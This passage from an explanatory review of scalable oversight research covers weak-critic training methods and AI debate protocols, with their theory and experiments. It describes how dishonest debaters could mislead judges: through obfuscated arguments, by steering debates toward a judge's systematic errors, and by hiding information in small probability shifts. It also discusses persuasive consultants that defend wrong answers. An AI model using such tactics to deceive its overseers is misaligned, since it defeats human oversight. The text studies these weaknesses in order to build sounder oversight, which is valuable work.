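| Best, reused | 80.3% | 92.4% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| Random, reused | 72.2% | 87.4% | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| Worst, reused | 68.2% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 88.0% |

On GPQA, the worst misleading critiques lowered the four-attempt score by 6.6 points. On IFEval, even the worst critiques were much better than none. The model may be able to fix many IFEval responses just by rereading the instructions, regardless of the critique's content.

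Jin and colleagues take the success of the best critiques as evidence that good advice carries over from one answer to another. A simpler possible explanation is that these critiques name the correct option, which would also help every answer to that question. Using the answer key to pick critiques would tend to select ones that do this.

In a further test with reasoning models, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B's solutions to 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The smaller model solved 40% of the problems in one attempt. With its critiques, the larger model's score rose from 43 problems (71.67%) to 45 (75.00%). With two or four attempts, the critiques made no difference. A gain of two problems could easily be chance, so the evidence that weak critics help strong reasoning models is thin.

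### Training on weak critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already received a critique. In each round of training:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using the critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check that it is relevant and useful.
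5. The strong model learns from the critiques that remain.

The last step is a form of distillation, which normally means training one model to imitate another. Here the teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the critique. Both read the original answer token by token, and each assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Training reduces

the sum over tokens of KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities),

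where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. If a critique warns about a missing case, for example, the teacher may give more probability to words that introduce that case. The student learns to do so without the warning.

On IFEval, this raised Phi-4's average accuracy from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. For science questions, the researchers used smaller models, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base criticising Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on 121 questions held out from training rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% in the sixth round, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. Picking the best round after seeing the results makes the gain look larger than it would be on new questions.

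The filter uses the correctness of the revised answers, so training a model this way requires an answer key. A critique can pass even if the first answer was already right and the strong model did not use it, as long as the critique seems relevant. A developer with an answer key could also reward correct answers directly, and the paper does not report whether the critiques would improve on that.

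Weak models' mistakes may also be useful. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *CRITICL* that small and large models from the same family make similar kinds of errors. They collected wrong answers from small Qwen models, had GPT-4o-mini criticise them, and put some of the critiques in Qwen2.5-72B's prompt. Qwen2.5-72B then averaged 59.2% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.3% with five ordinary worked examples and 59.0% with a vote among five answers. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, this is not evidence that weak models write good ones.

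### Rewarding accurate verdicts and useful advice

Two projects from 2025 found that training a critic to judge whether an answer is right does not reliably teach it to help the author fix the answer, or vice versa.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, first rewarded a critic only for the results of the answering model's revisions. When they rewarded either the correctness of the revised answer or the change in correctness, the critic became too conservative. It spoiled fewer right answers but did little to fix wrong ones. They then gave a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for leaving a right one right. This made the critic too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but did not spoil fewer right ones. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other kind.

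Their solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns 1 for a correct verdict on the original answer and 0 otherwise. In the second, its reward is

r + 0.2 × v,

where r is 1 if the revised answer is correct and v is 1 if the verdict was correct. A further penalty keeps the critic close to the version that came out of the first stage. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems.

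| Critic | Author's accuracy after revision | Critic's verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewarded for revisions only (an earlier method, CTRL) | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, leaving out the first training stage lowered accuracy after revision from 48.6% to 47.6%, and leaving out the second lowered it to 45.9%. The difference between two-stage training and ordinary reward for revisions is much clearer in the verdicts than in the revised answers. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains over having no critic, because voting among revised answers did better than voting among three times as many unrevised ones.

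In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate a stronger model's critiques. The resulting critic correctly judged 80.6% of solutions to the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but its critiques raised the accuracy of the model that wrote the solutions only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and its advice was vague. The 80.6% may also overstate its skill, because rejecting every solution would have scored 85.6% if the solutions were right at the writing model's usual rate of 14.4%.

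RefCritic's reward has two parts:

reward = J + λ × R.

J is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. R applies only when the critic rejects a wrong solution. The author then writes eight revisions, and R is the share that are correct. With λ set to 1, the reward is 1 for accepting a right solution, 1.375 for rejecting a wrong one if three of the eight revisions are correct, and 0 for a wrong verdict. To save computation, the researchers trained with λ at 0 for 600 steps, then at 1 for another 300.

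The table shows the author's accuracy on the 2025 examination when it revised the solutions the critic rejected. In each column, the author and the critic started from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

| Critic | Qwen2.5 | Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 49.1% |
| Untrained | 14.5% | 50.0% |
| Trained by imitation | 15.0% | 51.3% |
| Then rewarded for verdicts | 18.5% | 55.1% |
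| Then rewarded for verdicts and revisions | 21.2% | 56.3% |

Some of the last improvement comes from longer training. When the Qwen2.5 critic trained for the same 300 extra steps but was rewarded only for its verdicts, the author model reached 19.6%, so rewarding revisions added 1.6 points. Better verdicts alone help because the author model retries more of its wrong solutions and keeps more of its right ones.

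The reward also favours rejection. If the critic thinks a solution has probability p of being right and expects a share s of revisions to succeed, accepting the solution has an expected reward of p, while rejecting it has an expected reward of (1 − p)(1 + s). When s is 0.5, rejection has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 60%, so training encourages the critic to reject some solutions it considers probably right. Such rejections do less damage when the author can recover from bad advice than when a judge relies on the verdict.

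A critic could also earn this reward by solving the problem and giving the author the answer. Tang and colleagues removed examples that risked revealing solutions from the imitation data, but the later reward does not penalize this. The trained critics still got better at finding errors. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step in a solution, the Qwen2.5 critic's score rose from 49.7 to 68.0 and the other critic's from 68.8 to 77.1, although neither had trained on labelled steps. Unlike critics trained to win debates, these critics gained nothing by persuading a judge of an error that didn't exist.

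Critique-RL and RefCritic both require an answer key during training, and their main experiments pair a critic with a solver built on the same model. RefCritic also tests its 14-billion-parameter critic on stronger models, using the critic's verdicts to discard solutions before a majority vote. With 32 solutions per problem, this raised the accuracy of QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, by 1.5 points over an unfiltered vote and by 1.1 points over a vote filtered by QwQ's own verdicts. QwQ was not given the critiques, so the test does not show whether they would have helped it revise its solutions.

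## Why debate could let a weak judge settle hard questions

Debate is meant for cases where the judge can't tell whether a fault a critic reports is real. The two sides keep arguing, narrowing their disagreement until it concerns something the judge can check.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers. Alice says it is 50,007, but the true total is 50,000. The judge has time for a few additions but not for the 1,023 needed to compute the total.

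Alice has to state the totals of the first 512 numbers and the last 512. She says 25,310 and 24,697, which add up to 50,007. Since her overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong. Bob has added up the numbers himself and knows that the second half comes to 24,690, so he disputes that half. Alice then gives a total for each 256 numbers in it, and Bob again picks one he knows to be wrong. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, which Alice says is 49 and Bob says is 42. The judge looks it up and Bob wins. The judge has checked ten additions and read one number.

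If Alice had started with the right total, she could have given true half-totals at every split, and Bob would have had no false one to pick.

This works only under certain assumptions. Alice must commit to both half-totals before Bob chooses one, or she could move the error into the half he doesn't choose. The judge must add correctly and see the true value of the disputed number. Alice and Bob must want opposite verdicts, because if Bob were helping Alice, he could choose a correct half-total. Bob must also know which half-total is wrong. Here he only has to add to find out, but on harder questions this assumption is the most likely to fail.

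Irving and colleagues tested how much it helps to make debaters commit to an answer. In their game, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

### From sums to PSPACE

The same paper proves a much more general result using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The judge in the proof is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Such a judge can decide the problems in the class P on its own, and those in the class NP if a model gives it evidence to check, such as the factors of a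 number.

A debate adds replies. Alice can force a win if

there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where q is the question, the x's are Alice's statements, the y's are Bob's, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Complexity theorists believe that each extra round lets the judge decide more problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

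One such problem is counting the primes among the roughly 10³⁰ numbers with up to 100 binary digits. Alice states the count for the whole range and for each half, Bob picks a half whose count he disputes, and they repeat the process on that half. After 100 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Another such problem is deciding who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves. The debaters play the game out, and the judge only has to check the moves and count the score. In both cases the debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Each side chose its moves to win, so that path is evidence about the branches the debaters skipped.

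The theorem places no limit on the debaters' computing power. Alice and Bob must both be able to work out the prime count to debate it. The theorem also doesn't show that training would lead real models to play optimally, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies. In one possible training failure they describe, both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. Models that play almost optimally might still mislead the judge. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute, so the researchers suggest using the same model for both sides. The judge in the proof is also a program that never makes a mistake, unlike a person or a language model.

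### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They use cross-examination. For the 1,024 numbers, Alice would write out all 1,023 partial sums at once, and Bob would point to one that does not equal the sum of its two parts. The judge would read ten bits to see which one Bob chose, then check three numbers.

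In general, Alice writes out the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates with two inputs each, and Bob points to a faulty gate. The judge then reads at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3

bits, which is 23 for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. If the judge would normally run a long program to decide who won a debate, Alice can write out that program's steps too, and Bob can point to an error in them. Any problem in PSPACE therefore needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

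No method can do much better. A judge that reads k bits, choosing each one based on those before it, has fewer than 2ᵏ positions it could possibly read. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so k must be at least 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read "around 20" bits for such a question, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the minimum, and the upper bound rises with the size of the circuit, although the judge still reads very few bits.

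These figures cover only what the judge reads. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and what they write may be enormously long. Reading a single bit is also much easier than most judgments people would have to make in practice, such as whether a statistical assumption is reasonable.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into several parts. At least one part must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

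For example, suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a standard test that quickly shows it isn't, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice then divides all the numbers that could be its smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these claims is false. To find it, Bob would have to factor the number, which is far larger than any number of this kind that anyone has factored. He can guess, but his chance of being right is small at the first split, and his chance of being right every time shrinks with each further split. Alice can make this argument without knowing which claim is false.

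The judge can't solve this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob says there must be a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a number that really is prime, and the two debates would look alike. In this case the judge could run the test itself, but there may be no such test for a harder question.

The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number, as real models can't. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in the earlier experiments, so training may well produce them.

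### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids obfuscation by giving up the repeated splitting. Alice writes out an entire computation, including every point where it would require a person's input, and Bob challenges a single step. He can check the steps one at a time, so Alice can't hide a flaw inside a claim that is too hard for him. The protocol is called doubly-efficient because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's.

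People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one version of the protocol works with probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out its steps:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. For example, she might say that a person would answer "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 0.7, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
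3. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate and says that Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge collects many answers to that one question and compares the average with Alice's figure. If he never does, the last bit is the verdict.

The shared random number prevents Alice from choosing the outcomes she likes. Without it, a liar debating a process involving chance could pick a series of plausible outcomes that together lead to a very unlikely result. Irving and colleagues had noticed this weakness in their own proposal.

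In the last step, the judge collects 192 × d² × log 100 answers, where d is 150 × K, rounded up, and K measures how much errors in single judgements can affect the final result. This number does not grow with the length of the computation, but it is already more than 19 million when K is 1. Constants like these usually make a proof simpler, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer answers.

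The bigger problem is the amount of writing. To defend a program, Alice would have to document how every piece works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If a claim rests on 99 subclaims, each of those on 99 more, and so on for five levels, there are 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. In doubly-efficient debate Alice has to cover all of them, whereas a debate that splits claims follows one path down to a single claim.

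Alice also has some freedom when the verdict is correct, because the judge ignores errors in her probabilities smaller than 1/(4d). She can shift many probabilities slightly and still win. Holland and colleagues show that she can use these shifts to convey information unrelated to the question, and that the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest that Bob should look for small errors that persist over many rounds, which would limit this but not prevent it.

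### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, goes back to splitting claims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
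4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until it reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

In the prime number example, Bob knows that one of the 100 claims is false but not which one, so he gives each a 99% probability of being true. To win, Alice would have to show that he is wrong about a particular range. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't do this, and Bob wins.

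This creates a problem for an honest Alice whose number is prime. Bob can still give each of the 100 claims 99%, and he is now wrong about each by only one percentage point, which is too little for Alice to exploit reliably. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not have a large effect on the truth of the main claim. An argument that needs all 100 of its parts is unstable, while one with plenty of independent evidence is stable because a little doubt about each piece does not overturn it.

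Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice can beat any Bob if she is right, can answer the subclaims herself and can find a stable way to split her claim. They also prove that if she is wrong, an honest Bob can win on average over many questions, whether or not her argument is stable, without much more computing power than she has. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. This lowers the true positive rate to protect the true negative rate, which is the better tradeoff if the verdicts are a training reward.

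How useful this is depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs look like a poor fit, because most fail if a single step fails. The guarantee for Bob also assumes Alice's strategy is fixed and Bob then adapts to it, but both may keep changing during training. The original version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

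### The price of a sensitive argument

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same set of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and they debate that one next.

Suppose the judge would accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If most do not, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of the papers she counted don't belong, and checking one of her 66 at random will expose an error about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 do, one wrongly counted paper is enough to change the result, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. Bob would object that this second argument is too sensitive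 to a single error.

The exact measure of sensitivity, ρ, comes from giving each subclaim a weight. The weights must be large enough that any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, so over d levels

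P(Bob catches a false answer) ≥ 1 / ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, this chance is 1 in 1,024. If they ran the debate 5,000 times, Bob would catch a false answer more than 99% of the time, and the judge would decide at most 5,000 simple claims instead of 9.5 billion. Bob has to understand the structure of the argument, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false. The guarantee holds on every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

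Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can succeed with many fewer than ρᵈ judgements if it treats human judgement as a black box, which the debaters can consult but not look inside. When an argument needs all its parts, ρ equals the number of parts, and a debate takes as many judgements as checking everything. In the sum of 1,024 numbers, for example, both half-totals must be right, so ρ is 2. If Bob picked a half at random at each of the ten splits, he might have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the wrong number. Debate was efficient in that example because Bob could add, so he could work out which half-total was wrong instead of guessing.

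### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Both debaters started as Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters. The debates used multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages that are often several thousand words long. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claims.

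After each round of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). Every fifth round, they also trained the prover, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers. There were at most 100 rounds, so they updated the prover at most about 20 times.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs hardly differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

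The paper's abstract describes this as agents converging to "degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator or convey no information. The measurements fit the simpler description that the prover had barely started to learn. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because rewards that favour honesty in theory may be hard for a model to learn from. That may be true, but their experiment can't show whether the rewards or the weakness of the models caused the failure, and they list model size and computing power among its limitations.

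The test is therefore weak evidence against the theory. The theorem applies when the prover can split a claim sensibly and answer the parts, and the estimator can reach reasonable probabilities. These models could do neither. The judges were also far stronger than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for judges who are weaker. The experiment does show that the right rewards are not enough to make small models learn the game. It did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Irving made a similar complaint in an online discussion, that later experiments on supervising strong models have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. A better test would use capable models and arguments with a known flaw that is hard to find.

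### When the judge is wrong

Even a perfect protocol depends on the judge's verdicts on the simplest claims. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat these verdicts as correct by definition. If the judge gets a simple claim wrong, the protocol can produce a wrong answer even when it works as designed.

Occasional slips are the easier kind of error to correct. Zhang and colleagues analyse a person who questions a single model and sometimes makes mistakes in checking its replies. Each extra check catches more false claims but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. In the debate over 1,024 numbers, the judge makes ten additions and reads one number. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all eleven right only about 80% of the time. Repeating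 the debate and taking the majority verdict would correct most such errors.

Repetition does not help if the judge always makes the same mistake. Suppose it always reads one of the 1,024 numbers as 31 when it is really 37. Alice can claim a total that is 6 too low and, at each split, put the error in the half that contains this number. Bob disputes the correct half every time, but he loses when the judge reads the last number as 31. Bob could use the same number to defeat an Alice who gave the true total. The judge reads 99.9% of the numbers correctly, but a dishonest debater can still win by steering the debate to the one it misreads.

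Voudouris, Witte and Akata examined this weakness in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that this work shows systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a judge must be reliable on the claims an adversary could steer it towards, not just on average. The UK AI Security Institute had sketched a safety argument based on debate. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), it identifies systematic human error as a weak point and discusses protocol changes that would partly address it.

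Another possible remedy, suggested by Irving and colleagues, is a jury of several judges who decide by majority vote. Voudouris and colleagues argue that the jurors should be diverse so that they do not all share the same bias. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven language models, but none of their methods significantly improved the panel's accuracy. Discussion tended to help panels that mixed models and assigned personas, and to hurt panels made of copies of one model. The debaters had no training against these panels, so it is unknown whether they could learn to find the errors that all the jurors share.

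## Debate that supplies evidence the judge lacks

Most experiments with language models use a simpler kind of debate than the theory does. The debaters argue in ordinary prose, and the judge reads everything they wrote and picks an answer. In the first successful experiments, the judge couldn't see the text the question was about, so the debaters could help it by showing it evidence as well as exposing each other's bad reasoning.

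### How debate and consultancy work

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran their debates as follows:

1. The judge receives a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong.
2. The researchers assign one answer to each of two debaters, which can read the story.
3. Each debater writes an opening argument of up to 150 words without seeing the other's.
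4. A program checks every passage that a debater marks as a quotation, and labels it verified if the same words appear in the story.
5. In each of two further rounds, the debaters read the transcript so far and write again, both at the same time.
6. The judge reads the full transcript and picks an answer.

Some experiments use sequential turns, in which the second debater can reply to the first within the same round. This gives the second debater the last word, but Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that it made no significant difference. The order of the answers matters more, because language models often favour an answer for its position. Khan and colleagues therefore had the model judge each debate twice, once in each order.

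Consultancy follows the same steps with one model, the consultant, which argues for its assigned answer while the judge asks questions between rounds. The consultant gets 300 words per round, so the judge reads about as much as in a debate. The researchers run each question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once the wrong one, and average the results.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

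A judge that always trusted such a consultant would be right half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison as a worst case, meant to represent a model that has learned from human ratings to sound right whether or not it is. Assigning answers at random also makes the comparison with debate fair, because neither setup gives the judge a hint before the arguments start.

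In assigned consultancy, the model argues for an answer picked at random. In practice, people would ask the model for its own answer, and a capable model is usually right. Gemini Pro 1.5, the consultant in the 2024 DeepMind study, chose the correct answer to 88% of the questions that came with a text, so a judge that always accepted its choices would have scored 88% on those questions. Assigning answers at random discards this information. If debate beats assigned consultancy, then hearing both sides is better than hearing one side picked at random, but asking the model for its answer might be better still.

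In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger proposed letting the consultant choose its answer. He argued that this can work even if the model might be dishonest, as long as training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. In open debate, one debater chooses an answer and the other must defend the alternative.

### Short debates that did not help

The first tests, with people as writers and judges, found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that most of these experiments use. The writers also chose up to three short excerpts to support each argument. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to pick an answer. They did best with the story and the excerpts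 but no arguments, and worst with only the story.

Each writer had worked alone, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. One question asked what mainly concerned an alien ship that had captured some people. The correct answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was that it was taking them to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the captives arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer inferred that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it quoted the ship as saying that its masters only want to question and examine the captives.

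Judges who saw only the excerpts answered 74.8% of the questions correctly. Those who also saw the arguments answered 72.8% correctly after the first round and 72.2% after the second. The remaining answers were wrong or left blank. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

These are good tests of what arguments add because the comparison group saw the same excerpts. But the judges could also look things up in the story for a few minutes, so they depended less on the debaters than judges in later experiments did.

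### Gains when the judge cannot see the story

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge. They recruited 19 people, including 12 from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. A debater could quote at most 250 characters per round, out of stories that averaged 27,700. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, and earned a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

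where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Answering 50% at the start scores −1, and giving the correct answer 80% after two extra rounds scores about −0.42. A confident mistake is very costly.

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and both people and language models as judges. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer in the two studies.

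| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and being able to read all of it.

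GPT-4 was a poor debater in the earlier study. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also worse than people at misleading judges. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but when GPT-4 did the same, judges still chose the correct answer 87% of the time. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges chose it only 74% of the time. Judges could often recognize GPT-4's clumsy lies, but it had no equally clear way to show that it was being honest.

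Only the debates between people scored better than answering 50% at the start and stopping there. They averaged −0.89, while the other three arrangements averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. Judges in those three arrangements were right at least 74% of the time, but they lost points for the extra rounds and for being too confident when they were wrong.

### More persuasive debaters

Debate can work as a training method only if it keeps working as the debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested this without training any models. A debater wrote several versions of an argument, and another model that had not read the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debaters were generally more persuasive when there were more versions to choose from.

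The researchers then held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of this selection, and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then

P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

GPT-4 Turbo with 16 versions to choose from was rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 with no selection, so it should win about 69% of their debates.

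Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. When copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was therefore more accurate with higher-rated debaters. In consultancy, however, more selection made consultants better at defending wrong answers in particular, and the judge's accuracy fell.

Debaters in this game seem to win largely by finding good quotations, which would explain the result. Higher-rated debaters used more verified quotations, and weaker ones were more likely to make quotations up. The most common cause of people misjudging a debate, present in 67% of such cases, was that the honest debater had quoted the wrong passages. A debater that reads more carefully will find more support for the true answer, because the story contains more evidence for it than for the false one.

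The result may therefore not hold where a debater cannot prove what it quotes. Khan and colleagues warn that without the quotation check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it. Developers had also trained the models to be honest, and the models sometimes conceded when assigned a wrong answer, which gave the judge the right answer without having to weigh the arguments. The researchers chose questions with tempting wrong answers to make concessions less common.

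### Nine tasks and four judges

All of these results come from one dataset and from judges who lacked the text. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether debate would also help judges that have all the facts but less ability. They used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and two possible answers to every question:

- In three tasks, the debaters could quote a text that the judge did not have. These were QuALITY, yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), and graduate-level science questions (GPQA) with an expert's explanation as the text.
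- In five "closed" tasks, the judge had everything the debaters had. They covered school and college subjects (MMLU), grade-school maths (GSM8K), formal logic (PrOntoQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and GPQA without the explanations.
- In one task (MMMU), the questions came with images that the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, though only the last could read images. Each judge also answered the questions without help from another model.

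Debate outperformed assigned consultancy in all three groups of tasks. Outperforming direct answering is harder, but debate is useful only if the judge does better with it than alone. The table shows whether a judge was more accurate after a debate than when it answered directly without the text.

| Judge | Judge lacks the text | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
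| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate made no significant difference on the image questions. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the closed tasks, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters. GPT-3.5 showed a significant gain (p = 0.037) and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not, but with this many comparisons, one result at that level could easily be chance.

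In the tasks based on a text, every judge did best when it read the text. Even Gemma 7B did better with the full article than with quotations a stronger model had selected. Debate is therefore a substitute for reading, useful when the text is too long or unavailable to the judge.

Khan and colleagues had seen similar failures in preliminary tests. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks, debate beat simpler prompting methods only on TruthfulQA. Claude 2 did no better on MMLU after reading arguments by the stronger GPT-4 than it did alone.

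A weak judge can also miss a good rebuttal. The DeepMind team read 12 logic-problem debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

Cutting the debate from three rounds to one did not significantly affect accuracy, and neither did using a debater's first draft instead of the best of four. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relies on its own reasoning and disregards the debaters' better arguments. Higher-rated debaters raised accuracy in the tasks with a text, though by less than Khan and colleagues had found, and hardly changed it in the closed tasks.

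### When the model chooses its side

Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images, less often than on questions with a text. In open consultancy, judges found it about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In open debate, they sided with its choice somewhat less often than in open consultancy when it was right, and much less often when it was wrong.

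This did not make debate more accurate overall. In the tasks with a text, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. An example with invented rates shows how debate can catch more errors and still not score higher. Suppose the model is right about 84 of 100 questions:

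| | Judge accepts right choices | Judge accepts wrong choices | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
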